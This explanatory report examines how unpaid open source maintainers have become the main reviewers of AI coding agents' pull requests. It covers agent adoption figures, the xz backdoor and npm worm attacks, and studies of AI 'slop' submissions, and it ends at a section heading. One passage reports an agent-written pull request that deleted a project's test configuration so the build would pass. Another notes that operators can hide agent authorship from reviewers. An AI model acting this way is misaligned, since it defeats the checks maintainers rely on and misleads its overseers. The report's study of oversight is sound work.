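# Unpaid Open Source Maintainers as Overseers of AI Agents

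## Who maintains open source software, and how did they come to check AI agents' work?

Open source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on. An open source project consists of that code, the people who look after it, and the public place where they work on it. This is usually a repository (a store of files with their full history) on GitHub, Microsoft's code hosting platform. Anyone who proposes a change is a contributor, even if they are new to the project. Only maintainers can accept a change into the project. They can also publish its releases, the numbered versions that other people install.

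Contributors usually propose changes through pull requests, which show the lines to add or remove, with a description and room for discussion. Automated jobs, known as continuous integration, then build the software with the change included and run the project's tests. A maintainer reviews the change by reading it and perhaps trying it out, then merges it into the project's code, asks for alterations, or closes the pull request. In busy projects, maintainers first sort pull requests quickly, a step called triage, to decide which ones deserve a full review.

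This matters beyond the project itself because programs depend heavily on one another. A dependency is a piece of software that another piece needs to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a company that installs one package may receive dozens that it never chose. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) points out that the state of a single library can therefore affect many projects that depend on it, directly or indirectly. According to GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*, 96% of all code bases contain open source software, and it makes up 77% of a given code base. Researchers at Harvard and the Linux Foundation, an industry body, drew on 12 million observations of open source libraries in use at more than ten thousand companies. They found that only a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely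 used software, as Bly (2024) reports in *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study*.

### From a prompt to other people's machines

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. The model proposes a step, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the tests. The software around the model carries out the step and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as done. Some agents then open a pull request by themselves.

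Take an invented case. A small library that reads dates out of text fails on one unusual format, and a stranger who uses the library tells an agent to fix it. The change travels like this:

1. The agent works on the fix. Its operator, the person who set it running, can approve each edit and command as it comes, or can switch on automatic acceptance and go and do something else.
2. The agent stops with a finished change. The operator can read it and try it out before anyone else sees it. Nothing forces them to.
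3. The agent opens a pull request on the library's repository, and continuous integration runs. The tests catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to write a test for.
4. A maintainer triages the pull request, reviews it, and merges or closes it. Other people can read it and comment, since the repository is public, but they cannot merge it.
5. A maintainer publishes a release to a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. This is a chance to look over everything that has gone in since the last release. In a one-person project, the person looking is the one who merged it all.
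6. Companies and other projects take up the new version. A developer there can read what changed before updating, provided that they know the library is in their software at all.
7. The package runs on other people's machines. Anyone who notices a fault can report it, though by now the code is already in use.

If an agent's operator accepts every action automatically and never reads the result, the maintainer who reviews the pull request is the first person to look at the code. The maintainer may well be the only person who ever reads it if the library is deep in a company's dependencies.

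As Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, a pull request started by an agent has to pass through the same review and merge process as any other. This is only limited reassurance, because the person with merge rights decides what that process involves, and somebody who runs an agent on their own repository can often merge its work unread.

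### What the operator, the maintainer and the user company can each check

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and having the power to stop or correct it. An outsider who spots a bug in a project but cannot block it is not providing oversight, and neither is a maintainer who merges code without reading it.

The operator has the best view of the agent's work. They know what they asked for, can see which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, and can interrupt it at any moment. They can also write standing instructions into files that the agent loads on later tasks, so a correction can apply beyond the current task.

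A maintainer normally gets only the changed lines, the description, the test results and any replies to their questions. They can reject the change, but closing a pull request does not stop the agent, and its operator can immediately direct it to another repository. Many agents sign their work, for instance as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes), but Robbes and colleagues note that operators can disable these traces in the agent's settings. A maintainer may therefore oversee an AI agent without knowing it, believing that they are reviewing a human newcomer's patch.

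Companies that use the software receive it as a released package. They can stay on an older version, replace the library or send a fix back to the project. Many have little contact with the people upstream. In a report on Europe, the Linux Foundation (2025) found that 42% of organisations actively contribute to the open source projects they depend on, while 30% use open source and contribute nothing back. Contributing is not the same as checking, but a company where nobody works on a library is badly placed to judge a change to it.

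### A job that nobody assigned

Maintainers were deciding which contributions to accept long before there were agents. When projects ran on mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes that effort as an imperfect filter that shut some people out but meant most contributions came from someone who had engaged with the project. Pull requests made contributing much easier, as intended. Generative AI has since cut the time it takes to produce one to seconds, but the time it takes to review one has not fallen as much.

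Review also rested on unwritten assumptions, which Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, spell out. Reviewers assumed that a patch had a human author who understood it, that somebody could vouch for where it came from, and that contributors should put in effort of their own because reviewers, often volunteers, have limited attention. A pull request from an agent whose operator reads nothing meets none of these expectations, yet it lands in the same queue and looks much like the others.

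Maintainers became overseers of AI agents by accident, because agents began submitting work to projects where maintainers already reviewed changes. People become maintainers by starting a project or by earning the trust of those who run it, and they have the right to merge changes so that they can keep the software working. That right is valuable enough that the attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor spent years obtaining it. No AI developer, operator or regulator chose maintainers to oversee agents, and nobody asked whether they were willing.

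Maintainers who became overseers by accident may still be qualified for the role. *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) reports that more than half of the maintainers who answered a 2024 survey by the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public programme that finances open source infrastructure, had over ten years of professional experience in software engineering. The experienced project leaders interviewed for *Invisible Labor* (2025) mostly earned their living outside open source and contributed because they believed in it.

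### How widely developers use coding agents

Hora and colleagues put the adoption of coding agents in early 2026 at close to 30% of GitHub projects and 76% of new ones. Both figures are the upper ends of ranges and come from work by an overlapping group of researchers.

For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects for traces of agents, such as configuration files, instruction files and signed commits. For a companion paper, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the search on projects created after August 2025 and measured the older ones again. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) provides an earlier measurement.

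| Date of measurement | Projects | Share with traces of coding agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | GitHub projects | 15% to 19% | *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 projects | 22.2% to 28.7% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 older projects | 26.5% to 32.9% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Early April 2026 | 12,794 new projects | 71.8% to 76.2% | Robbes and colleagues |

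The lower figure in each of the 2026 ranges counts projects with at least one visible trace, and the upper figure allows for hidden use. For example, 73% of new projects with agent files also had commits that pointed to an agent. Another 1,510 projects had such commits but no agent files. Robbes and colleagues assumed that these were only 73% of the projects that used agents without agent files, so they raised the number to about 2,062.

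One file is enough for a project to count as an adopter here, but many adopters used agents far more than that. Among adopters, agents had visibly assisted more than a fifth of all commits in 41% of the new projects and 21% of the older ones.

The 76% figure may be too high or too low. It may be too high for new projects in general because the sample included only projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a project a few months old is more likely to meet those thresholds if agents are writing it. It may be too low because Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote many of the new projects' supposedly human commits without signing them. Those commits added a median of 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects, a jump the researchers consider implausible for people typing by hand.

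A bigger limitation for understanding oversight is that agent files and commits enter a project's code only when someone with merge rights accepts them. These studies therefore mostly describe maintainers who use agents themselves or accept their output, and provide little information about the contributions from strangers that maintainers reject. When the maintainer also operates the agent, one person does the checking that an operator and a maintainer could otherwise do separately.

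Pull request counts measure the flow of work more directly. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) tallies activity on the company's platform each year. Drawing on it, EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that over 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the March number. Rojas adds that GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects, and that 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

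Volunteers may never see most of those 110 million, because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, where companies review their own employees' work. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) is a better guide to the software that others depend on. It covers about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, classes as critical. There too, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose, from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. This measure is narrower than GitHub's, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

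### How many maintainers are unpaid, and how many work alone

The usual figure for unpaid maintainers is 60%, from a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company whose business was paying maintainers from its customers' subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 44% called themselves unpaid hobbyists who would appreciate some pay, and 16% were unpaid and wanted to stay that way. Another 24% did maintenance as part of a salaried job.

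The Sovereign Tech Fund's survey, from the spring of the same year, had 536 respondents. Swillus reports that 33% of them received nothing for their maintenance work but would like to, and around 30% earned something from it but too little to live on. GitHub describes this as a third of maintainers being unpaid, but the unpaid share of respondents was probably higher, because the 33% leaves out anyone who is content to work for nothing. The fair comparison for the 33% is Tidelift's 44%, which is not much higher.

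Neither survey drew a random sample. Tidelift's respondents chose to take part, and the Fund was asking for help in designing a paid fellowship, which would tend to attract people who wanted one. Both surveys also date from before coding agents came into wide use, and later articles mostly repeat their figures. FOSS Force's *Open source powers the world, but who should keep it running* (2025), for instance, repeats the finding that a third of maintainers are unpaid, and adds that three people or fewer maintain almost three quarters of the surveyed projects. A large share of maintainers, somewhere between a third and three fifths, probably work unpaid, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

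In August 2025 the blog Open Source Security (2025) examined the records of ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of 11.8 million open source projects. About 7 million had a single maintainer. The catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known count had only one maintainer.

Plenty of single-maintainer projects surely have no users, but about half of the 13,000 or so npm packages with more than a million downloads a month also had just one maintainer. The pattern broke only among the ten packages with over a billion downloads, nine of which had more than one. Some lone maintainers are paid because they do the work as part of a job, and the catalogue holds no information on pay. About 900,000 people looked after npm's more than 4 million single-maintainer projects, which is more than four projects each on average.

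## What did the xz backdoor show about relying on a volunteer?

The compression library xz had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, when a stranger sent him a small patch in October 2021. By early 2024 the stranger was publishing xz's releases, and two of them contained a backdoor that could have let its author run commands on Linux servers worldwide. The case predates the surge in AI-written pull requests, but xz already relied on a volunteer to decide which strangers' code to accept, as projects receiving those pull requests do now.

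### From a harmless patch to a backdoored release

Collin started the project in 2005. The xz format compresses files to about 70% of their size in the older gzip format, and Linux distributions (operating systems assembled from thousands of packages, such as Debian and Fedora) came to depend on it. Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language, reconstructed what happened next from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

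On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a file of editor settings to the project's mailing list. More patches followed, and Cox sees nothing wrong with these early patches even in hindsight. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

The complaints began that April, when a "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches spent years on the mailing list, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, said that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that people should remember "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed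 sympathy but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin pass the project on. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, false identities that the attacker used to make one person's wish seem widely shared in the community. Many of the email addresses involved never turned up anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the encryption keys on some of the complainers' email accounts dated from the day of their first message or a few days before. The dates suggest that these accounts were new but don't prove it, since users can generate new keys for an old account.

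Jia Tan merged changes directly into the repository on 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, and published a first release in March 2023. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's 1,020 commits, 307 mailing list messages and GitHub records to see what the attacker did with this position. Most of the work was dull and useful. Jia Tan wrote more documentation and translations than code, answered users' questions, announced releases, and gradually took over most of Collin's chores.

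The hidden code went in on 23 February 2024, and Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. A second backdoored version, 5.6.1, followed on 9 March. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version adopted. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen", who had sent xz two patches in 2023 and otherwise left no trace online, asked Debian to adopt it too. Both distributions put backdoored versions into their test editions.

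Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring software performance. He wanted little else running on the machine, and noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced the activity to xz's library, then remembered an odd error from his own automated tests a few weeks earlier. "Really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote in a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024). In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a login attempt that used to take 0.3 seconds took 0.8, and added that he was not a security researcher. The bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

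### What more review could have caught

Both review and trust failed at xz, and the two failures call for different remedies. Review fails when nobody examines a change, or when someone examines it and misses the harm. Trust fails when a project lets someone who will abuse the privilege skip review.

The attacker hid the backdoor in two places. Most of it was in the repository, inside the library's test files. These hold compressed data that nobody can read as text, and xz's documentation had said for years that many of them were made by hand and had no source that was easier to read. The part that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that a maintainer uploads for distributions to build from.

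A second reviewer might have noticed something wrong with the test files. Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, so a reviewer who asked what they were for might not have received a convincing answer. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that projects store the commands that generate a test file, so that reviewers can see how it was made.

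Collin probably handled a sabotaged change himself and didn't see what was wrong with it. In late February 2024, a change with a subtle typo silently switched off a security feature. The project's history lists Collin as the person who committed it. Cox thought that Collin had probably missed the typo, but allowed that Jia Tan might have forged the entry. Collin later checked the whole history and reported no signs of such forgery in his review notes on the Tukaani site, the project's home.

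Fault reports were another chance to catch the backdoor. On 4 March, Red Hat's distributions began to show memory errors in the library, caused by the backdoor. Users normally report such problems to the maintainers, but Jia Tan handled this one, committing a sham fix on 8 March and shipping a repaired backdoor the next day. A second active maintainer who investigated the errors independently might have found the backdoor three weeks before Freund did.

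Lins and colleagues also discuss the usual remedy, a rule that nobody can merge a change without another authorised person's approval. This would have helped little at xz in 2024, because one of the project's two maintainers was the attacker, Jia Tan. Only Collin could have reviewed Jia Tan's changes, and he had told the mailing list that he had little attention to spare.

### What reading the code could not have caught

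Collin's page on the incident, *xz backdoor*, confirms that the trigger was never in the repository, so reading commits would not have revealed it. Somebody could have compared the release archive with the repository and asked about the differences, but such differences were normal. C developers commonly add generated files to their archives, and distributions are used to it. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that a hosting platform generates automatically from the repository. For 9, they couldn't establish exactly where the code had come from, and the rest used archives that the projects had prepared or distributed separately, as xz did.

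Digital signatures didn't stop the backdoor because they only show who made a file, and Jia Tan signed the bad archives with Jia Tan's own key. The signatures were useful afterwards, when Collin could vouch for every archive he had signed.

Closer scrutiny of the earlier patches would not have exposed the attacker either. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. In xz, Przymus and Durieux found eight malicious commits, all from 2024. They mention a few habits that look suspicious in retrospect, such as rapid changes in apparent expertise and disproportionate time spent on the project, but concede that keen, skilled volunteers behave in much the same way. Lins and colleagues point to one dubious patch from November 2021, in which Jia Tan replaced a function in a different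 project with a less safe version. That project's reviewers merged it without noticing anything odd, and it is still unclear whether the patch was connected to the backdoor.

The decisive failure came in 2022, when Collin gave a stranger the right to merge and release. It's hard to call this careless, because he had seen more than a year of the stranger's good work, he needed the help, and his users seemed to be asking for it. If he had turned away everyone he couldn't vouch for, xz would still have depended on one overstretched person. A company would at least have known its employee's legal identity, but Lins and colleagues consider even that a weak protection, since a malicious employee will take care to make sabotage look like a mistake.

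That decision then affected people who had never dealt with Jia Tan. In 2023 Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open source software, to leave a feature of xz out of its tests. A bot labelled the request as ready to merge because it came from one of the project's recognised maintainers. A Google engineer later explained that each project decides which parts the service tests. Debian was the next possible checkpoint. When the news broke, LWN editor Jonathan Corbet observed that Debian had no xz maintainer of its own, only people who made occasional updates and normally focused on other things.

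The xz case partly supports a common defence of open source, that anyone can inspect it. After a slow login made Freund suspicious, he could examine the source code and the archives without asking anyone's permission. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that Freund could discover the backdoor only because the project was open. But the first bad archive had been public for almost five weeks before his discovery, and nobody had found the backdoor by reading it.

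Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), estimates that the whole operation cost perhaps two million dollars, with less than a million for two years of a competent engineer's time and another million or so for the backdoor itself. Secret access to most Linux servers would have been worth many times more, possibly billions. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make building trust cheaper, because much of that work was routine documentation and translation.

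### Maintainers deceived, replaced or robbed

The xz attacker deceived Collin into sharing control. Six years earlier, the person who attacked event-stream, a package on the npm registry, needed much less patience. According to Cox, the attacker asked whether the original author wanted somebody to take over maintenance. Researchers discovered in 2018 that event-stream contained disguised code that stole bitcoin from users of Copay, a wallet app that included the package. Because the attacker had replaced the maintainer, no honest maintainer was left in charge who could have reviewed the malicious change.

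Two weeks after Freund's warning, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, described a failed attempt at deception. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many widely used JavaScript projects, had received similar emails under different names. The senders urged it to update one of its projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, without saying which, and wanted to become maintainers of that project. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its staff saw a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and notified the US government's cybersecurity agency.

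OpenJS had advantages that Collin lacked, including written security policies and a council that received the emails. It also faced a much cruder approach, since the senders had done hardly any work on the project, whereas Jia Tan had done a great deal on xz. The episode is therefore little evidence that a foundation would have stopped Jia Tan.

The alert lists warning signs, including requests for maintainer status from unknown people, endorsements by other unknown people, and false urgency. It also advises maintainers to notice how messages make them feel, because the sender may be trying to make them doubt themselves and feel they aren't doing enough. The messages Collin received in June 2022 fit this description fairly well, but many sincere users write messages like these too.

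In June 2024 OpenSSF warned about people faking a track record. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) reports that unknown accounts were approving pull requests closed or merged more than a year before, so that their profiles showed approvals in well-known projects. OpenSSF had not seen this lead to an attack.

Since then, most of the publicly known trouble on npm has come from attackers who steal access and so don't need to win anyone's trust. Shai-Hulud, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself), went through npm in September 2025 and again that November. It steals login credentials from the computers of developers who install an infected package, then uses any that allow publishing to publish infected versions of more packages.

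A variant called ChainDrop appeared on 4 August 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that attackers got into the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with around 127 million downloads a week. They put malicious files directly into the main code and immediately published a release, so there was no pull request to review. Muncaster counted more than 430 compromised packages, with a combined two billion installs a month. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a count three times as high.

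Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, and The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports one more infected package in October. Trent's blog post *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026), a commentator's account, attributes these attacks to the same cycle of stolen credentials and says that the pattern went from novel to ordinary within the year. In all of them, the attackers used stolen publishing rights that the maintainers had not knowingly shared with anyone.

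Patient deception may be more common than the known cases suggest. A worm that infects hundreds of packages in a day attracts attention at once, while somebody like Jia Tan behaves well for years. Cox finds it unlikely that people would stumble on the first major attack of this kind within weeks. He writes, "Perhaps we were extremely lucky, or perhaps we have missed others."

### What has changed since 2024, and what has not

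Collin did much of the cleanup himself. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and reinstated it on 2 April. He then had to review almost three years of commits, and he published clean releases at the end of May 2024. In ACM Queue's *Lasse is not available at this time. Please leave a message*, Poul-Henning Kamp, a veteran open source developer, objected to the idea that any of this was Collin's problem. "Lasse is not our lackey", he wrote, and he blamed everybody who had relied on volunteers for decades without supporting them.

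The xz project was stronger after the attack. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with xz after the disclosure, compared with 19 active developers during the last stage of the attack. The news presumably drew most of the 322, but a long-standing contributor also became the second maintainer.

Some distributors changed where they get their source code. Arch Linux switched to building xz from its repository on the day that Freund privately reported the backdoor, and the Haiku operating system moved to repository snapshots two days later. Building this way would have left out the backdoor's trigger. A malicious maintainer could still put an entire backdoor in the repository, but other people might read the code there.

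Other projects have cut their dependencies. The backdoor could reach OpenSSH, the remote login program, only because several Linux distributions had linked it to systemd, which manages services and used xz. Systemd's developers had discussed removing the link to xz before the attack began. They merged the change on 5 March 2024, after the first backdoored release, and Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack. As of April 2025, OpenSSH's developers were looking for ways to make the distributions' link to systemd unnecessary. Cutting dependencies may be the most reliable kind of fix, since nobody has to judge whether a contributor is honest, but it works only for dependencies that a project can do without.

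Provenance is a signed record of which repository and automated build produced a package. It is meant to close the gap between repository and release, and it would expose an archive that a maintainer had altered by hand. However, the ChainDrop packages and all ten malicious versions that Socket found had valid provenance. The records were accurate. Attackers who control a maintainer's account can put their code in the real repository and let the real build system package it. Automated scanning has gaps too. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a worm payload that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware checks in four releases.

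There has been less progress on deciding whom to trust. The OpenSSF and OpenJS alert recommends having a second developer review changes "if possible", even a maintainer's own, and periodically checking who holds which rights. Many heavily used npm packages have only one maintainer, who would have to recruit someone before a second review was possible, and recruitment is how Jia Tan gained access to xz.

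Projects could also check identities, as Debian's package maintainers already do by meeting in person and inspecting each other's documents before they vouch for a newcomer. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could ask for a government-backed digital identity when they promote a contributor to maintainer. They also caution that criminals can steal an identity or pay somebody to lend one, and that developers of privacy tools may be in danger if a hostile government learns their names. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government summit on supply chain security in July 2025 still stressed the importance of knowing who had been involved in developing the software they use. Przymus and Durieux list stricter vetting of new maintainers among the practices emerging after xz, but nearly all the concrete changes they describe are to code, build systems and security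 tools.

The closing slides of Cox's April 2026 MIT lecture, *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, list what still needs fixing. He wants npm to stop installing the latest version of every dependency by default, because that default gives a malicious release a quick route to users. He also wants GitHub and npm to take credential theft more seriously, and asks why they require a second proof of identity at login when a stolen access token works without one. He asks of the next xz, "Did we miss it?", but proposes no fix for that slower kind of attack.

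## How much AI-generated code reaches maintainers, and how good is it?

Popular projects received only about 7% more pull requests in 2025 than the previous two years would have predicted, although maintainers often describe AI-generated contributions as a flood. Nearly all the extra pull requests came from people who contributed to the same project more than once. A few projects do receive hundreds of low-quality AI-generated submissions, and the number grew quickly in 2026. Projects merge most of the pull requests that agents write, but in the fairest comparisons they merge a somewhat smaller share of pull requests from agents than from humans.

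### How far pull requests rose in 2025

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool curl, has compared AI slop to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which a server receives so many requests that it can't answer the genuine ones. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They first collected complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open source mentors, where people described too many submissions, plausible-looking but poor code, and "drive-by" contributors who sent one change and never came back. If these complaints held generally, projects should have received more pull requests in 2025 and merged a smaller share of them. The change should also have shown up among one-time contributors, who submit a single pull request or issue (a bug report or request) to a project.

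Afroz and colleagues chose 294 projects with at least 5,000 stars and steady activity since 2023, starting from a directory that points newcomers to beginner-friendly tasks. These projects received 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues between January 2023 and December 2025. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025 as if earlier patterns had continued, and compared the forecast with the actual figures.

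| Contributors | Pull requests per week, against forecast | Share merged, against forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 520 more (+6.80%) | 0.01 lower (−1.06%) |
| Recurring | 497 more (+6.91%) | 0.03 lower (−3.45%) |
| One-time | 25 more (+5.84%) | 0.09 lower (−18.18%) |

The 520 extra pull requests a week average fewer than two for each of the 294 projects. The percentages imply a forecast of about 7,600 a week across all projects, so the average project received roughly 28 a week instead of 26. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the extra pull requests each week.

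The 18.18% figure is a relative fall and sounds worse than it is. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged fell by about nine percentage points, from about 50% to 41%. These contributors sent around 450 pull requests a week across all the projects, so about 40 more went unmerged each week, or one per project every seven weeks. Recurring contributors' merge rate fell by only three percentage points, but they sent so many more pull requests that around 230 more went unmerged each week.

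These numbers don't look like a surge in pull requests from strangers. However, "recurring" contributors aren't necessarily trusted, because the group includes anyone who points an agent at a project and sends five pull requests in an afternoon. It also includes companies' employees. Kibana, Elastic's data dashboard, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The rise of 181 is more than a third as large as the total excess across the 294 projects, and Elastic's staff presumably wrote much of it. Averages like these can also hide a small project that is overwhelmed.

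Maintainers often complain about things other than the number of pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents on how agents are changing the way people contribute code, including nine policies or statements from maintainers. All nine raised unsettled expectations between maintainers and contributors, and seven raised uncertainty about who is responsible for a change. None of the nine named volume or strain on infrastructure as a problem, though maintainers were among those who said that reviewers couldn't keep up. Reviewers could fall behind even with a modest rise in pull requests if each one took longer to review.

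### Why the forecast may mislead

Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group, since agents could reach any project on GitHub. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as the growth of GitHub, would look like an effect of AI. They also didn't observe who used AI. They began the "after" period on 1 January 2025 because complaints from all three of their sources converged on that year. But agents spread gradually rather than arriving on a particular date.

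The researchers also ran placebo tests, in which they pretended that the surge had started in January 2024. If the model is sound, these tests should show no significant effects. There were none for pull requests, but there were some for issues, so the issue figures were already departing from their earlier pattern before 2025. Issues were 8.12% below the model's forecast in 2025, but the failed placebo tests make it hard to attribute that shortfall to AI.

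The merge rate estimates are also inconsistent. If the rate fell by 0.03 for one group and 0.09 for the other, and the mix of the two groups barely changed, the overall fall should be between those figures, but the model estimated it at 0.01. Forecasting each group separately can produce this mismatch, but it means that changes of one or two percentage points are within the method's error. The fall among one-time contributors is large enough to take more seriously.

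The data also stop in December 2025, which is old for such a fast-moving subject. GitHub's chief operating officer told the podcast AI & I that agents created 17 million pull requests in March 2026 alone. The sample may also miss the projects under the most pressure, because Afroz and colleagues excluded any that had turned off pull requests. Treude and Baltes warn that such projects disappear from every sample of new pull requests, which makes the sample look healthier if those projects were the worst affected.

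### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, using data through the end of July 2026. Fed-up maintainers sometimes rename or label a pull request, so the search covered titles and labels containing terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". Removing 173 false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects.

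The first of these dates from July 2024, and until September 2025 there were at most five in any month. The number jumped to 50 in October, dropped back, and then climbed from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. June and July were almost as high, at 327 and 335.

Two projects received about 42% of all the slop pull requests. Transformers, a machine learning library from the company Hugging Face, received 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, received 291. The median for the 76 projects was between four and five. Click's 291 came from 256 different accounts, which fits the complaints about strangers. Across all the projects, 1,074 accounts sent at least one slop pull request. Most sent only one, but a single account sent 52.

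The typical slop pull request was small, with one commit, two changed files and 33 added lines. Raskin and colleagues compared the slop pull requests in their sample with 166,884 pull requests from a 2014 study, which predates coding agents, and found the same median number of commits and changed files. Maintainers therefore can't identify slop by its size. They also can't rely on contributors to disclose it, because only 13.9% said at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% said so after a maintainer asked. Two thirds of the slop pull requests linked to an issue, so many at least claimed to address something already on the project's list.

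Projects closed 97.9% of the slop pull requests without merging them, half of these within about six hours, and merged only 11. Maintainers did 90% of the closing, and bots did about 6%. The low merge rate is weak evidence about AI-generated code in general, because maintainers mostly use the slop label for pull requests they have decided to refuse.

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each one. A pull request could have several reasons. These were the most common:

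| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests | 82 | 68 |
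| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little sign of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |

The paper reports that most of the pull requests were closed without a stated reason, but the 439 it counts are only about a quarter of the sample. The counts in its table add up to slightly less than the number of pull requests classified, so the table may leave out some that were closed without explanation.

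Technical failure was uncommon among the stated reasons. Only 42 of the pull requests failed to build, fewer than duplicated somebody else's work. Many of the others might have run well but been of no use to the project, which only someone who knows the project can see. In one of the few more worrying cases, a pull request removed the configuration for a project's automated tests so that the build would pass, which Raskin and colleagues take as a possible sign that nobody was controlling the agent. Maintainers cited outright opposition to AI in just nine cases.

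"Looked AI-generated" is a guess, and the contributor may be unable to disprove it. Contributors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some said they had not used AI at all. Some of these pull requests may therefore be beginners' own work.

The total of 1,786 is nonetheless a lower bound on slop in these projects. The search found only pull requests with one of the chosen words in the title or label, so it missed bad contributions that maintainers closed without adding one. Some pull requests also disappear completely, as seven did between the search and the coding. The researchers could not estimate how many they had missed. The rising trend is less certain than the minimum, because "slop" was becoming a more popular word and maintainers may have begun to label pull requests that they would once have closed without a label.

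### How often projects merge agents' work

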